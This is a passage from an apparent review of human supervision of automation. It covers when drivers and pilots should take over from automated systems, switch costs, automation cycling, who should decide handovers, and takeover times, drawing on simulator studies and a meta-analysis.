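The person is the better choice when failures are very rare, because the machine's extra false alarms then outweigh the benefit of missing fewer failures. When failures are ten times as common, the machine is better.

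### When an aid costs more than it saves

Switching also takes time and effort when a person hands a task to a machine. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) used this to explain why people ignored a working autopilot.

Five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter on 30-minute missions, searching for cargo and enemy craft. They also had to type commands for four other helicopters, and the scout coasted to a halt if nobody was steering it. An autopilot could fly the scout to a chosen point, but it used more fuel and flew at no more than 75% of top speed. The experimenters expected people to fly by hand and switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type.

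None of the five people timed their use of the autopilot to their typing. Two used it almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two alternated but were no more likely to use it while typing. Setting a destination and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. Some commands were also urgent, and delaying them could lose one of the other helicopters.

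Kirlik modelled the task as a Markov decision process, a method for finding the choice in each situation that earns the most points over the long run. The autopilot earns one point per second. The table gives a simplified version of the calculation for a skilled pilot who earns 1.4 points per second and has to type for 10 seconds after every 40 seconds of flying. In this version, switching the autopilot off takes one second, and no points are earned during a switch.

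| Strategy | Points per cycle | Length of cycle | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fly by hand | 56 | 50 s | 1.12 |
| Use the autopilot while typing, 1 s to engage | 66 | 52 s | 1.27 |
| Use the autopilot while typing, 8 s to engage | 66 | 59 s | 1.12 |

In Kirlik's full model, a pilot this skilled should always fly by hand if engaging the autopilot takes more than about seven seconds. If the pilot also loses five points for each second of delay in typing, switching is worthwhile only when the autopilot takes a second or less to engage. A pilot who flies no better than the autopilot should leave it on throughout.

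The model shows that ignoring the autopilot while typing could have been sensible, but it cannot show why the pilots acted as they did, because there were only five of them and no precise measure of how much a delay harmed their performance. Kirlik (1993) presents the approach as a way to check, before building an aid, whether a well-adapted operator would use it. If people leave an aid switched off, its designer should therefore measure how long the aid takes to engage before concluding that they distrust it.

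The downside of acting may influence drivers too. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a survey in which regular users of partial automation watched videos of motorway driving and said what they would do. Owners of systems that allow some manual steering were more likely than other owners to want to move over within the lane. In their cars, a small correction does not end the assistance, so S is low. But the survey recorded only stated intentions, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways.

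### Judging whether the machine will fail

A driver cannot know p directly, but can watch how the car behaves and compare it with what a person would do. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, looked for signs of this comparison on real roads. They collected 16,446 clips of Level 2 systems switching off, from 364 drivers, and selected the 6,206 in which the driver went on following the lane or the car in front. They excluded clips in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

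Wang and Zhou estimated how a person would have driven by fitting a model to 822 cases in which drivers had taken over behind another vehicle. The model predicts braking mainly from "looming", which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a lorry 50 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.1 per second. For the period before each takeover, the researchers then started the model from the car's actual speed and position, simulated one second of human driving, and compared the result with what the car had done.

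Drivers were more likely to end the assistance the more the car's looming exceeded the model's. An excess of 0.01 per second was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second, after adjusting for speed and looming itself. This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car does not brake as a person would.

But the effect is modest. Adding the excess to a statistical model raised its score for predicting disengagements from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Drivers who rely on this cue will also sometimes intervene needlessly, because a car that brakes later than a person would may still stop in time.

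Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, of which 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those 323 cases, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. Some of these may have been silent failures, though the recordings do not show the cause.

### Evidence against time

A driver who waits learns more about whether the car will cope but has less time to act. The threshold formula leaves this out, because it assumes that stepping in always prevents the failure. If stepping in works only with probability q, the condition becomes:

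p > (S + F)/(qM + F)

With S at 1 and q at one half, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%. A driver who waits too long gains less by stepping in, so it can be right to act early on weak evidence.

Danger often keeps growing after the driver steps in. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This pattern is partly expected, since drivers tend to step in when a gap is closing. The data also cannot show what would have happened if they had left the system on.

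The recordings also cannot show how long drivers took to decide. They capture the first press of a pedal or turn of the wheel, but the driver may have begun to worry several seconds earlier. In 65.6% of the cases involving braking or steering, that first action came before the system switched off.

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) timed the decision itself, but in easier conditions. They first asked 315 people to rate outcomes from −10 to 10. In one scenario, traffic might cross at a junction.

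| Driver's choice | Threat is real | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Carry on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Carrying on when the threat is real loses 9.53 points compared with avoiding it, and avoiding a threat that does not exist loses 2.52 points compared with carrying on. If M and F are these losses, and switching itself loses nothing more, the driver should avoid when the chance of a threat is above 2.52/12.05, or about 21%. When a system that is right 60% of the time advises carrying on, there is a 40% chance that it is wrong, so the driver should avoid anyway. If the system is right 90% of the time, that chance is 10%, so the driver should follow its advice.

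In a simulator, 54 other people made such choices after the system had told them its accuracy and suggested what to do. They followed its suggestions more when its accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. Across all the tasks, their choices scored an average of 15.4% below the best possible. They took about 3.5 seconds to choose, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this includes listening to the suggestion. The simulation froze until they pressed a key, but a car at 130 km/h would travel about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. A driver facing a silent failure also has to notice the problem and estimate the odds without help.

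When a further experiment limited the time to decide, people fell back on simple, cautious rules, such as always avoiding the possible collision. Zhang, Hong and colleagues treat this as a departure from rational choice. The average ratings support them, since at a 10% risk carrying on scores better than avoiding (2.1 against 0.8). But a scale that stops at 10 can't easily show how much worse a death is than a few lost seconds. For someone who considers a collision 100 times as bad as a needless stop, avoiding is the better choice above a risk of about 1%, and the cautious rule is correct.

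### Trust, sleepiness and embarrassment

Drivers' decisions also depend on what they think of the machine and themselves. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) predict in *A Framework of Automation Use* that people will use an aid according to the difference between its reliability and that of doing the task by hand. They distinguish disuse, using an aid too little, from misuse, relying on it too much. By this reasoning, drivers who overrate their own skill will step in too readily.

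Trust affects how much evidence the driver collects as well as how they interpret it. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring it. A trusting driver may therefore start with a low estimate of p and see less evidence that would correct it.

Drivers also switch systems off for reasons unrelated to failure. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, a survey of users of partial automation, 76% said they disengage the system when they do not trust it and 68% when driving is fun. Only 22% said they do so when they notice they are getting sleepy. A Level 2 system needs an alert supervisor, so leaving it on is unsafe for sleepy drivers, though it may look sensible to them because they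 would also drive badly by hand. The safe choice is to stop and rest, which the formula leaves out.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving Beta. Their reasons for stepping in included the car steering towards oncoming traffic, missing lane markings and reckless driving by others. Some also felt embarrassed about how the car's behaviour affected other road users.

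Leaving the machine in control can embarrass the driver even if the machine never fails. Counting this embarrassment, E, against leaving it alone lowers the threshold for stepping in to (S + F − E)/(M + F). With S, F and E all at 1 and M at 100, the threshold falls from about 2% to about 1%. An engineer who counts every disengagement as a sign of danger will therefore overestimate how often drivers expected a failure.

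### Deciding under mental load

A driver who is thinking about something else might step in later or judge the situation less well. Wagner tested this in two online experiments for *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, a 2023 thesis at North Carolina State University. Before each simulated driving video, participants had to memorise a route of arrows between two houses, under rules that made the task easy or hard. They then watched the car drive itself and pressed a button when they would take over, without receiving any takeover requests.

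In the first experiment, 72 people saw ambiguous hazards, such as a vehicle changing lanes. In the second, 85 people saw the automation begin to fail. Each person watched six videos, three with an easy memory task and three with a hard one.

In both experiments, higher load had no overall effect on how soon people took over or whether they did so within the correct period. Wagner found effects that depended on the order of the videos and on whether load rose or fell partway through, and suggests that a sudden change in load is itself demanding. But everyone's load changed after the third video, so there was no group with constant load for comparison, and the fall in correct takeovers after the change could equally be due to tiredness or boredom.

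The timings are also hard to interpret. In the second experiment, people whose load was about to rise responded to the third video an average of 26 seconds before the failure began, too early to be reacting to it, and to the fourth an average of 11 seconds after it. Pressing the button also brought up the memory question, so participants could press early to stop holding the route in mind, and there was no penalty for a needless takeover. The hard memory task may not have added much load in this experiment, since people answered 77% of its questions correctly, compared with 79% for the easy one. In the first experiment, the figures were 58% and 84%.

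These experiments measure how people decide while doing something else, but not how much mental effort the decision takes. Researchers have timed parts of the process, but those times do not measure effort either. People took 3.5 seconds to choose when they knew the odds, and Kirlik's pilots needed 5 to 10 seconds to engage the autopilot.

Workload ratings also do not separate the effort of deciding whether to intervene from the other demands of supervision. Participants who fill in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was, after a drive are also rating the effort of watching the road, resisting boredom and doing any side task. Drivers in the 40-minute vigilance experiment rated supervision as demanding, but we can only infer that deciding contributed to this. A direct test could have two groups watch the same drives, let only one group choose when to intervene,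 and compare how well both perform a side task.

### Showing drivers what the car perceives

A display can help the driver estimate p by showing what the car has detected. If the cones appear on the screen, the driver has less reason to step in. If the driver can see cones through the windscreen but the screen shows a clear lane, that is strong evidence that the car is about to fail.

*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) tested showing drivers the car's picture of its surroundings in complex urban traffic. Drivers disengaged the automation less often, and their takeover responses were no slower. Fewer disengagements are an improvement if drivers gave up only needless ones, but a danger if they also let real failures pass. The response times do not measure whether drivers would notice a hazard missing from the screen.

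The U.S. Department of Transportation summarises a simulator experiment in which displays designed to help drivers intervene on their own initiative reduced collisions by 56–90%. Drivers took hold of the wheel when they were on average 4.0 seconds from a collision with one display and 2.2 seconds with another. What a display shows can therefore affect how much time the driver has left to act.

Some displays show how uncertain the system is. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), Helldin and colleagues found that drivers who saw uncertainty as abstract bars took control sooner and trusted the automation less. In another study, a simple humanlike symbol for uncertainty increased trust and awareness of the situation. Lower trust is a good result if the system is unreliable at that moment. More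 information can also make the driver's job harder. In a third study, showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load.

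## What switching costs and who should decide it

The threshold for stepping in depends partly on what is lost by switching, and psychologists have measured one part of that loss in the laboratory. People respond more slowly and less accurately just after they switch tasks. Someone who has been judging whether digits are odd or even, for example, will be slower on the first digit they have to judge as large or small. The difference in performance between changing tasks and repeating one is called the switch cost. If it occurs at every handover, a system that keeps passing work back and forth could undo some of the good it does.

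### Taking over from an automated teammate

In *Do People Mentally Represent Automated Tasks?*, Hollearn and Miles (2019) looked for a switch cost when people took over from automation. They adapted an experiment in which a person and a teammate take turns at two intermixed tasks. After the teammate judges a digit as odd or even, the person judges the next one either the same way or as large or small. If the person is slower when the task changes, they must have had the teammate's task in mind.

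The switch cost disappeared when the teammate was an automated system. Hollearn and Miles conclude that people had not mentally represented what the machine was doing.

Taking over can still slow a person down when there is no switch cost. A switch cost is the difference in response time between changing tasks and repeating one, so it can vanish because both are slow. Suppose a person normally needs 600 milliseconds to repeat a task and 700 to change to another. After a takeover they might need 700 either way, because they have to prepare for either task from scratch. The switch cost would be zero, but no response would be as fast as an ordinary repeat. A person who has no trace of the machine's last task in mind is also slightly out of the loop.

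### Avoiding the effort of switching

People may avoid switching even when it doesn't slow them down. Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool (2026), in *Switching Between Cognitive Control States?*, asked 64 students to name animals in drawings that had an animal's name printed across them. The students could relax when the name matched the drawing, but they had to concentrate to ignore the word when it didn't, as when a drawing of a bird had the word DOG on it.

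The students chose repeatedly between two decks, each of which gave them 12 drawings, half with the wrong name. One deck changed between matching and mismatched drawings twice, the other nine times. Nobody told the students how the decks differed, and their average response times were almost the same with both (910 and 916 milliseconds). They still chose the deck with fewer changes 57.8% of the time.

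A second experiment, with 86 students, varied the number of mismatched drawings but kept the expected amount of switching equal. Students chose the deck with fewer mismatches 56.6% of the time, a result that concerns distraction rather than switching. The researchers then tried to combine the two. In the first attempt, 120 students showed neither preference, probably because the decks differed too little. In a later attempt with a different task, 130 people chose the less distracting option 60.9% of the time when it also involved less switching, and 55.6% when it involved more.

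Laboratory tasks like these are only loosely comparable to supervising a machine. Each response takes about a second, while a driver who takes over at the roadworks has to work out where the lane ends and what the traffic is doing. A delay of 100 milliseconds at 130 km/h uses up 3.6 of the 360 metres available. Most of the time and effort in a takeover probably goes into rebuilding a picture of the situation, which these tasks do not require.

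The choice experiments are better evidence of whether people will switch than of how well they will do it. An operator might leave a system in the wrong mode partly because changing it, and changing it back, feels like effort. The students' preference for avoiding switches was small, though, and they had nothing at stake. Most of them could not explain the preference, so designers who only ask operators why they leave a system on or off may not learn about it.

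### Automation cycling

Switching matters most when it happens often. For example, a flight computer might take over steering whenever the pilot is overloaded and hand it back once the pilot catches up. Resuming control is hard work, which can overload the pilot again, so the computer takes the steering back. Researchers call this repeated exchange automation cycling.

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, tested the effects of switching on six pilots in a simulator. The pilots used a stick to keep a moving cursor on a target while managing fuel and watching lights and gauges. Control of the cursor alternated between pilot and computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each pilot flew nine five-minute trials, combining the three cycle lengths with three levels of difficulty.

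The pilots tracked the target most accurately with the shortest cycles, which Scallen and colleagues had expected to be the most disruptive, and did significantly better with them than with 60-second cycles. Cycle length had no effect on the fuel or monitoring tasks. The pilots tended to report more time pressure and mental effort with 15-second cycles, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance.

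A second analysis found that the pilots tracked equally well in the first 15 seconds after each automated period, whatever the cycle length. Their errors must have built up later, during the longer stretches of manual control. Short cycles seem to have improved accuracy by giving the pilots a rest before this happened, so the result doesn't show that the switches themselves were easy. Every trial involved cycling, so the experiment cannot show how the pilots would have done without it.

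Five pilots completed a questionnaire afterwards. Most said the automation reduced their workload, but they found the changes moderately distracting, and three said they could not track at their best immediately after resuming control. Scallen and colleagues conclude that very short cycles disrupt performance. These reports and the effort ratings give that conclusion some support, but the tracking scores do not.

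They also propose a minimum time before control of a task can change again. A simple calculation shows what this would achieve. If each change causes c seconds of poor performance and changes are at least D seconds apart, the share of time lost is at most:

c/D

If each switch takes 3 seconds, a minimum gap of 15 seconds between switches limits the loss to 20% of the time, and a gap of 60 seconds limits it to 5%. But a long gap can also keep a task with an overloaded pilot when the computer should take it, so a designer would need an exception for emergencies.

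Designers can avoid cycling by dividing the task so that person and machine each keep a fixed part. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) named the costs of handing over as the main problem with cycling and tested a fixed division instead. Twelve pilots flew a simulator while monitoring its systems and dealing with ground targets. In one condition, the computer found and identified the targets and the pilot fired. In a second, the computer did all three steps, and in a third, the pilot did.

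According to Hancock, the pilots flew most accurately when the computer did all the targeting and least accurately when they did it themselves, although two of the averages printed in the paper contradict this. Full automation did not improve all their other tasks. They responded to system faults faster when they kept the decision to fire (3.28 seconds) than when the computer also fired (3.81 seconds). However, they may have been slower under full automation because they knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had hit. The experiment did not measure how much handovers impair performance, so it cannot show how much a fixed division of work helps by avoiding them.

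### The machine's decision or the person's

A fixed division of work between person and machine suits a steady workload, but a varying workload requires a decision about when to change the division. In adaptive automation the machine decides, based on events, the person's performance, bodily signals such as heart rate, or a model of how demanding the work is. This spares the person a decision but may surprise them. In adaptable automation the person decides, and so knows that a change has happened. But people most need help when they have the least time to arrange it. Kirlik's pilots, for example, found that engaging the autopilot took almost as long as the typing they would have done while it flew.

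In a study for NASA, *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) compared letting a person decide when a computer should take over a task with letting the computer decide. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs at a safe level, clicked on bars that turned red, and reset any of four gauges that read too high. In some sessions, the student decided when the computer should take over the gauges. In others, the computer took them over when the student's performance fell below a set standard, and either the student or the computer decided when to switch back.

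| Who switches the gauge task | Screen updates with the computer on the gauges | High readings dealt with | Updates with an accidental response while the computer had the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, both ways | 18.7 | 86% | 1.4% |
| Computer takes it, student takes it back | 52.9 | 92.5% | 6.1% |
| Computer, both ways | 30.1 | 86.9% | 9.4% |

Accidental responses, in which a student tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling, are a sign of mode confusion. They were rarest when students made every switch themselves and most common when the computer made them all. But when students made every switch, they used the automation least and dealt with fewer high readings than when the computer took over the gauges and left students to take the task back. The arrangement made no difference to how well students controlled the reservoirs.

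The students scored the most points when they were fully in charge, but resets by the computer had earned nothing. When Montgomery added points for those resets, the advantage disappeared.

### The machine proposes, the person confirms

In a second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery added a mixed scheme. The computer sounded a tone when it determined that the gauge task should pass from the student to the computer or back, and the student pressed a key to make the switch. If the student ignored the tone and the reason for it persisted, the display turned from white to red in steps.

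Under the mixed scheme, students dealt with 89.5% of high readings, compared with 86% when they decided alone and 95.1% when the computer took over the gauges by itself. They made no more accidental responses than under the automatic scheme, even though the computer prompted changes in both directions, which had coincided with the most errors in the first experiment. Montgomery suggests that making the switch themselves kept the students aware of the mode. This is plausible, but the second experiment did not repeat the fully automatic two-way scheme, so comparing it with the mixed scheme means comparing different people on slightly different tasks.

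Montgomery also compared a computer that acted as soon as performance crossed the threshold with one that waited until performance had stayed poor for two screen updates in a row. Waiting reduced use of the automation and raised the students' scores, though again the advantage was no longer significant after the scores were corrected. At medium difficulty, waiting was also associated with fewer accidental responses. Briefly checking that the problem is lasting may therefore prevent some unnecessary switches with little downside.

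A proposal can also come too early. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues studied this for the US Naval Research Laboratory in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*. Students supervised five simulated drones and had to steer them around hazards. A hazard flashed to warn that a drone was heading for it, but only the student could change the drone's course.

For some of the 45 students, the hazard flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, on average 41 seconds before the drone would arrive. For the others, it flashed only when a model based partly on their eye movements predicted that they would not act in time, on average 27 seconds before the drone would arrive. The number of damaged drones did not differ significantly between the groups (2.7 and 3.8 per session), but the reasons for the damage did. Students with the early warning more often looked at the problem, turned to something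 else and failed to come back in time. Those with the later warning more often missed the problem altogether, though this difference was only marginally significant.

In both groups, a machine prompted and a person acted, so the study does not compare adaptive with adaptable automation. It does show that a proposal has to be accurate. In an earlier experiment with 22 students, the warning flashed on either the right hazard or a random one. Students given random warnings had about twice as many damaged drones (4.0 versus 1.9) and looked at the warnings less than half as often.

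### The US Army's comparison

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army report, describes the most direct test with professionals. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flying hours, did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and watching warning lights. A computer could take over any of the tasks, and did each about as well as a novice or slightly better. The computer estimated the pilot's workload from the known demands of the tasks. When the estimated workload was too high, it picked a task to take over, and when the workload was too low, it picked one to give back.

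In half the sessions the computer made these changes and the pilot could not overrule it. In the other half it suggested them by turning a switch red or green, and the pilot decided. The researchers also varied whether pilots saw a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching. Each pilot flew for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. From time to time the simulation froze, and the pilot answered questions about what was on the display, what had been happening and what would happen next.

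| Average result | Computer decides, no panel | Pilot decides, no panel | Computer decides, panel | Pilot decides, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what was on the display (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding what had been happening (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score (%) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
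| Looking time spent on the fuel task while the computer ran it (%) | 18 | 12 | 33 | 14 |

Pilots understood the situation much better when they made the decision, and their radio scores were higher. One of the questions about understanding was which tasks the computer had recently taken over, and pilots would remember this more easily if they had pressed the switch themselves. But they did worse on questions about what was on the display at that moment, perhaps because they were also weighing up suggestions.

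The extra decisions did not make the work feel harder. Average workload ratings were between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions. But the computer was always available to suggest when to switch and which task to hand over, so the study does not show how pilots would have managed without this help.

When the pilots decided, they also spent less time checking the fuel task while the computer was running it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-judged trust, although the pilots' ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. The computer was designed to score only about 80% on that task, so some of the extra checking under the other arrangement may have been worthwhile.

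The report recommends letting the pilot decide and hiding the panel by default. Its averages support the first recommendation better than the second. With the panel on, pilots understood slightly less of what had been happening, but they predicted what would happen next more accurately and multitasked more efficiently. The report's text states the opposite for both of these results.

### Matching the arrangement to the situation

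People were most aware of the current mode when they made every switch themselves. This arrangement suits work in which a mode error is dangerous and the person has time to decide, such as choosing an autopilot mode in cruise. But in Montgomery's experiments, students who controlled every switch used the computer too little and so caught fewer high readings.

A machine that proposes changes can correct this if its proposals are accurate and there is time to answer them. The students supervising drones took 5.5 to 7.3 seconds on average to act after looking at a warning. That delay is acceptable with 27 seconds available, but not when a collision is two seconds away. Frequent proposals also take up time, as frequent switches do. If a proposal takes two seconds to consider and one arrives every 15 seconds, proposals take up 13% of the person's time.

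The machine has to act by itself when there is no time to ask the person. Vogl and colleagues would keep forced changes for emergencies such as an imminent collision, though they did not test such emergencies. Their results count against forced changes in routine work, where pilots lost track of what had been happening.

A designer who has the machine propose switches must also decide what happens if nobody answers. The machine can wait, as at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, or go ahead, as at Level 6. The better choice may depend on the direction of the handover. If a busy pilot doesn't answer an offer of help, a reliable machine can usually take the task without much harm. If the machine hands a task back and the pilot doesn't notice, nobody is doing it.

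This favours a rule that lets the machine take on work without waiting for the operator to answer, but requires an answer before it hands work back. In the closest arrangement in Montgomery's first experiment, the computer took over the gauges and the student took them back. This arrangement had the highest catch rate, and fewer mode errors than when the computer switched in both directions. Students also left the computer in charge for longest under this arrangement, so over months of use such a rule could leave operators with less practice.

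## How long people take to resume control

A machine that waits for a person's answer before handing work back needs an estimate of how long the answer will take. Most measurements are of car drivers, because a driver at motorway speed may have only a few seconds to take over.

### What researchers time

Takeover time is usually measured until the driver turns the wheel two degrees or presses the brake by 10%. These end points come from the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues list eight later papers that adopted them. Other researchers used a threshold for steering acceleration, and some accepted any input.

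Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take about the same time to get into position in different takeover situations, so an experiment that stops timing when drivers put their hands back on the wheel could miss a delay caused by a difficult decision.

Drivers of some cars must press a button to take over. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) timed drivers on a test track until they had switched the system off by holding down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. Every takeover time in the experiment includes those 0.6 seconds, whereas a turn of the wheel registers almost at once. Differences of a few tenths of a second between experiments may therefore come from the controls rather than the drivers.

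### What 129 studies found

In their 2019 meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The range is wide partly because drivers had very different tasks in the experiments. In one, they had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took almost 20 seconds. The overall average depends on which situations researchers chose to test, so it doesn't measure how long a typical driver needs.

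Zhang and colleagues used three methods to find out what makes takeovers faster or slower. In one, the within-study analysis, they compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as holding a phone and not holding one, and averaged the differences. This is the best evidence of cause and effect because little else varied within each pair, but each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies.

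The between-study analysis correlated the 520 means with 18 features of the experiments, such as the drivers' age and the type of alert. It used far more data, but experiments that differ in one feature often differ in others.

The third method, a mixed-effects model, estimated the effects of several features together and gave each study its own baseline. It predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time, T:

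ln T = 1.062 + the effects of the features present

The model adds each effect to the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects are percentage changes in the time itself. The table compares the three methods. A positive figure means a longer takeover time.

| Feature | Within studies | Correlation between studies | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | 0.53 | +59% (low urgency against high) |
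| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 0.30 | +26% |
| Visual side task | +0.29 s (hands-free tasks only) | 0.13 | +10% |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s (few studies) | 0.08 | +20% |
| Sound in the request | −1.41 s against a visual-only request (few studies) | 0.12 | −19% |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 s against a visual-only request (few studies) | −0.11 | −16% |
| Second takeover against first | −1.00 s | Not included | Not included |

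Available time and handheld devices have substantial effects by all three methods. Visual side tasks have a smaller effect in the same direction.

The evidence on sound is less consistent. Takeover times were slightly longer in studies that used sound, but sound shortened them in the other two analyses. The longer times are probably because experiments at Level 3 used sound more often and also gave drivers more time. The within-study figure for sound comes from at most five studies, too few for the researchers' test to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Even if all five found an effect in the same direction, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵).

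The paper's abstract lists practice among the findings that all three methods support, but only the within-study analysis examined it.

The model can also give a rough prediction for the roadworks. The driver has ten seconds, which counts as medium urgency (−0.219), in a Level 3 car (+0.285) that uses a chime (−0.213). The driver is reading (+0.098) and has to consider other traffic (+0.182). Adding these to 1.062 gives about 1.19, and e^1.19 is about 3.3 seconds. If the message were on a handheld phone instead of the car's screen, the prediction would rise to about 4.2 seconds. These are averages for people in experiments, nearly all in simulators, and many drivers would take longer.

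### Why a quick takeover can be a bad sign

Drivers take over faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies, in which average takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a three-second time budget, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven.

Zhang and colleagues explain this using Summala's distinction, from research on braking, between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, while one who is about to hit something will skip both. The second driver takes over sooner but knows less about the traffic. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that when time was short and mental workload was high, drivers responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering.

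Average takeover times can exaggerate the effect of urgency when they leave out drivers who crash before responding. Suppose five drivers would take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds to respond, however much time they had. If they have seven seconds, all five respond and the average is four seconds. If they have 4.5 seconds, the two slowest crash before responding and have no takeover time to record. The average falls to three seconds, although nobody has responded any faster. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages left out drivers who never reacted.

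Drivers may take longer to resume control when they have a larger time budget, but only up to a point. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget. In two other experiments on the list, adding three seconds to the budget hardly changed the average.

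People's willingness to take over affects how long they take most when there is no deadline. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a simulator study in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph. Nothing on the road required them to hurry, so the longest time does not show that anyone needed that long.

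Trust can also make drivers less willing to act. *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond when a car swerves by itself to avoid a hazard, cites earlier findings that people who trust automation more are slower to take over and more likely to do nothing. This is another reason why a slow response doesn't prove a lack of ability.

The two causes of delay call for different design responses. If drivers are slow because they have to put down a laptop, a better place to put it would help, but if they are checking the mirrors, hurrying them could make the takeover less safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that a low average takeover time is not necessarily a good design target.

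### Side tasks

A handheld device delays drivers much more than a visual task that leaves their hands free. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which moving the arms from the side task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. The meta-analysis found no significant effect from tasks that mainly involved listening or mental effort.

*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) found a similar pattern in experiments on Level 3 alone. It measured each effect in standard deviations, which describe how far takeover times typically fall from the average.

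| Comparison | Studies | Increase in takeover time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Active side task against monitoring the car | 12 | 0.66 |
| Task the driver has to put away against one they do not | 11 | 0.63 |
| Visual task against non-visual task | 9 | 0.33 |

If the standard deviation is 1.2 seconds, having to put something away adds about 0.75 seconds. Shi and Bengler suggest that the senses a task uses matter because some tasks let drivers begin part of the switch early. Someone listening to music can already be watching the traffic when the request comes, while someone playing Tetris has to look up first. How closely a task's mental demands resembled those of driving made little difference (0.10).

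Level 3 systems allow drivers to do other things, so an experiment in which drivers only watch the road will underestimate how long they take to resume control in normal use.

### Alerts, age and practice

In a simulator study described in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, every driver received both a sound and a visual warning when the automation failed, but half said they had not seen the visual one.

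Sound helps less if drivers would notice a visual alert anyway. Liang and colleagues report results from Yoon and colleagues for drivers who were talking on the phone or watching a video. Those on the phone took 2.56 seconds with a visual alert, 2.32 with a sound and 2.22 with sound, vibration and a visual alert together. For drivers watching a video, the times were 2.42, 2.23 and 1.95 seconds. In both cases, drivers were about 0.2 seconds faster with sound alone than with a visual alert, far less than the 1.41-second difference in the meta-analysis. The type of alert may therefore matter less than whether the driver notices it.

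Drivers resumed control an average of 0.58 seconds faster when they received any request to do so than when they received none. They were also 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate a request, for instance from the traffic or the weather, though few studies tested this.

Age had no clear effect within studies on how long people took to resume control, even though some studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarise, older drivers with no side task took 2.41 seconds in light traffic and younger drivers took 2.58. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, where drivers were reading and the situation was less urgent, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

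Older people generally process information more slowly, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by driving cautiously and taking over promptly even when they don't have to. They may also get less absorbed in side tasks. In the between-study analysis, higher age was associated with longer takeover times (a correlation of 0.22), but studies with older participants also tended to use less urgent situations.

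Practice has a larger effect. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, many of the reported averages describe people who had already taken over a few minutes earlier. A driver who has not had a takeover request for months may respond more like a first-time participant, but hour-long experiments cannot show how long the benefit of practice lasts.

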